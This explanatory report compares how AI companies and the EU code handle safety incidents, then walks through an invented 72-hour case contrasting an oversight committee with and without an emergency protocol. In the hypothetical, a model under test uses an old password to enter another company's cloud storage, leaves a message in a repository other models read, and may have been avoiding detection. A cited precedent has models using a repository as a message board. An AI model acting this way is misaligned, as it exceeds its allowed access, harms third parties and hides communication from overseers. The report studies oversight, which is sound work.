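| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | 6 or 12 business days to disclose simpler cases | Safeguards required during development at the Critical level | When to tell the safety committee |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Promptly" to tell overseers; 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model | No approval on the relative-risk argument unless board and trust both agree | Whether to pause in most other cases |
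| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | Unclear | No general release without an approved safety case | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU code | The company decides whether an incident is reportable | 2 to 15 days to tell authorities | None in the incident rules | Whether an event fits a category |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a fixed deadline, in hours, for telling its overseers about an emergency. A committee that wants such a deadline will have to negotiate it with the company and make sure the engineers on duty know about it.

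### The same 72 hours, without a protocol and with one

In this invented case, the committee has five members. Three have served together for years, and two joined last month. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer discovers that a model being tested internally has found an old password and used it to enter another company's cloud storage. She stops the test within minutes.

Without a protocol, managers decide to find out more before alarming anyone. The chief executive phones the chair at 10 on Saturday morning. The chair quickly reaches his two old colleagues, but one newcomer is on a plane and he has only a work email address for the other. Four members meet at 8 p.m. They spend the first hour discussing whether four members can make a decision and whether the committee has the power to suspend tests. They agree that they need an outside expert, but the company's lawyers won't release the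 logs until she signs a confidentiality agreement, which takes until Monday morning. On Sunday another team runs a similar test, because nobody has told it not to. The committee suspends such tests at 4 p.m. on Monday, and the company warns the owner of the storage an hour later.

Under the protocol in the earlier table, the engineer calls a duty officer, who alerts all five members by 7 p.m. on Friday and suspends similar tests. By 9 p.m. three members are on a call, including the newcomer who isn't flying. The adviser has the logs an hour later, and the company warns the storage owner at midnight.

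| Hours after discovery | Without a protocol | With a protocol | Delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee learns of the event | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Similar tests stop | 70 | 1 | 69 |
| Committee first meets | 26 | 3 | 23 |
| Adviser starts on the logs | 62 | 4 | 58 |
| Storage owner hears of it | 71 | 6 | 65 |

Without a protocol, a luckier committee would lose less time than the table shows, and a real one could lose more, since OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face. But every delay in the table comes from something people could have settled months earlier: a phone number, a quorum, a signature or a default. A protocol helps the newcomers most, because the chair could reach his old colleagues without the call list but would need it to reach the newcomer who isn't flying.

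The difficult part begins on Saturday evening, when the adviser reports that the model left a message in a shared software repository that other models could read. Fried and Sabin describe a precedent in which OpenAI's models used an internal repository as a message board between training samples that were supposed to be separate. The protocol suspends only similar tests, so the members must decide whether to stop everything with access to the repository, which would halt much of the company's research.

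They also have to choose between two explanations. The engineers think the model was taking the quickest route to finish its task, while the adviser suspects that it was trying to avoid detection. The answer affects whether the event is legally reportable, whether a model that customers already use might do the same, and what the company should tell the public. A rule that every member gives an opinion before the vote would make it harder for the newcomers to stay silent, but it wouldn't help the chair judge how much weight to give their opinions. He can judge that better with his old colleagues.

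If managers want to resume the tests on Sunday, the default strengthens the committee's position because the managers need its vote. The committee must still be willing to refuse, and the company must obey. The committee without a protocol faces the same questions on Monday and can use at most ten hours of the adviser's work before the 72 hours are up, compared with 68 for the committee with a protocol.
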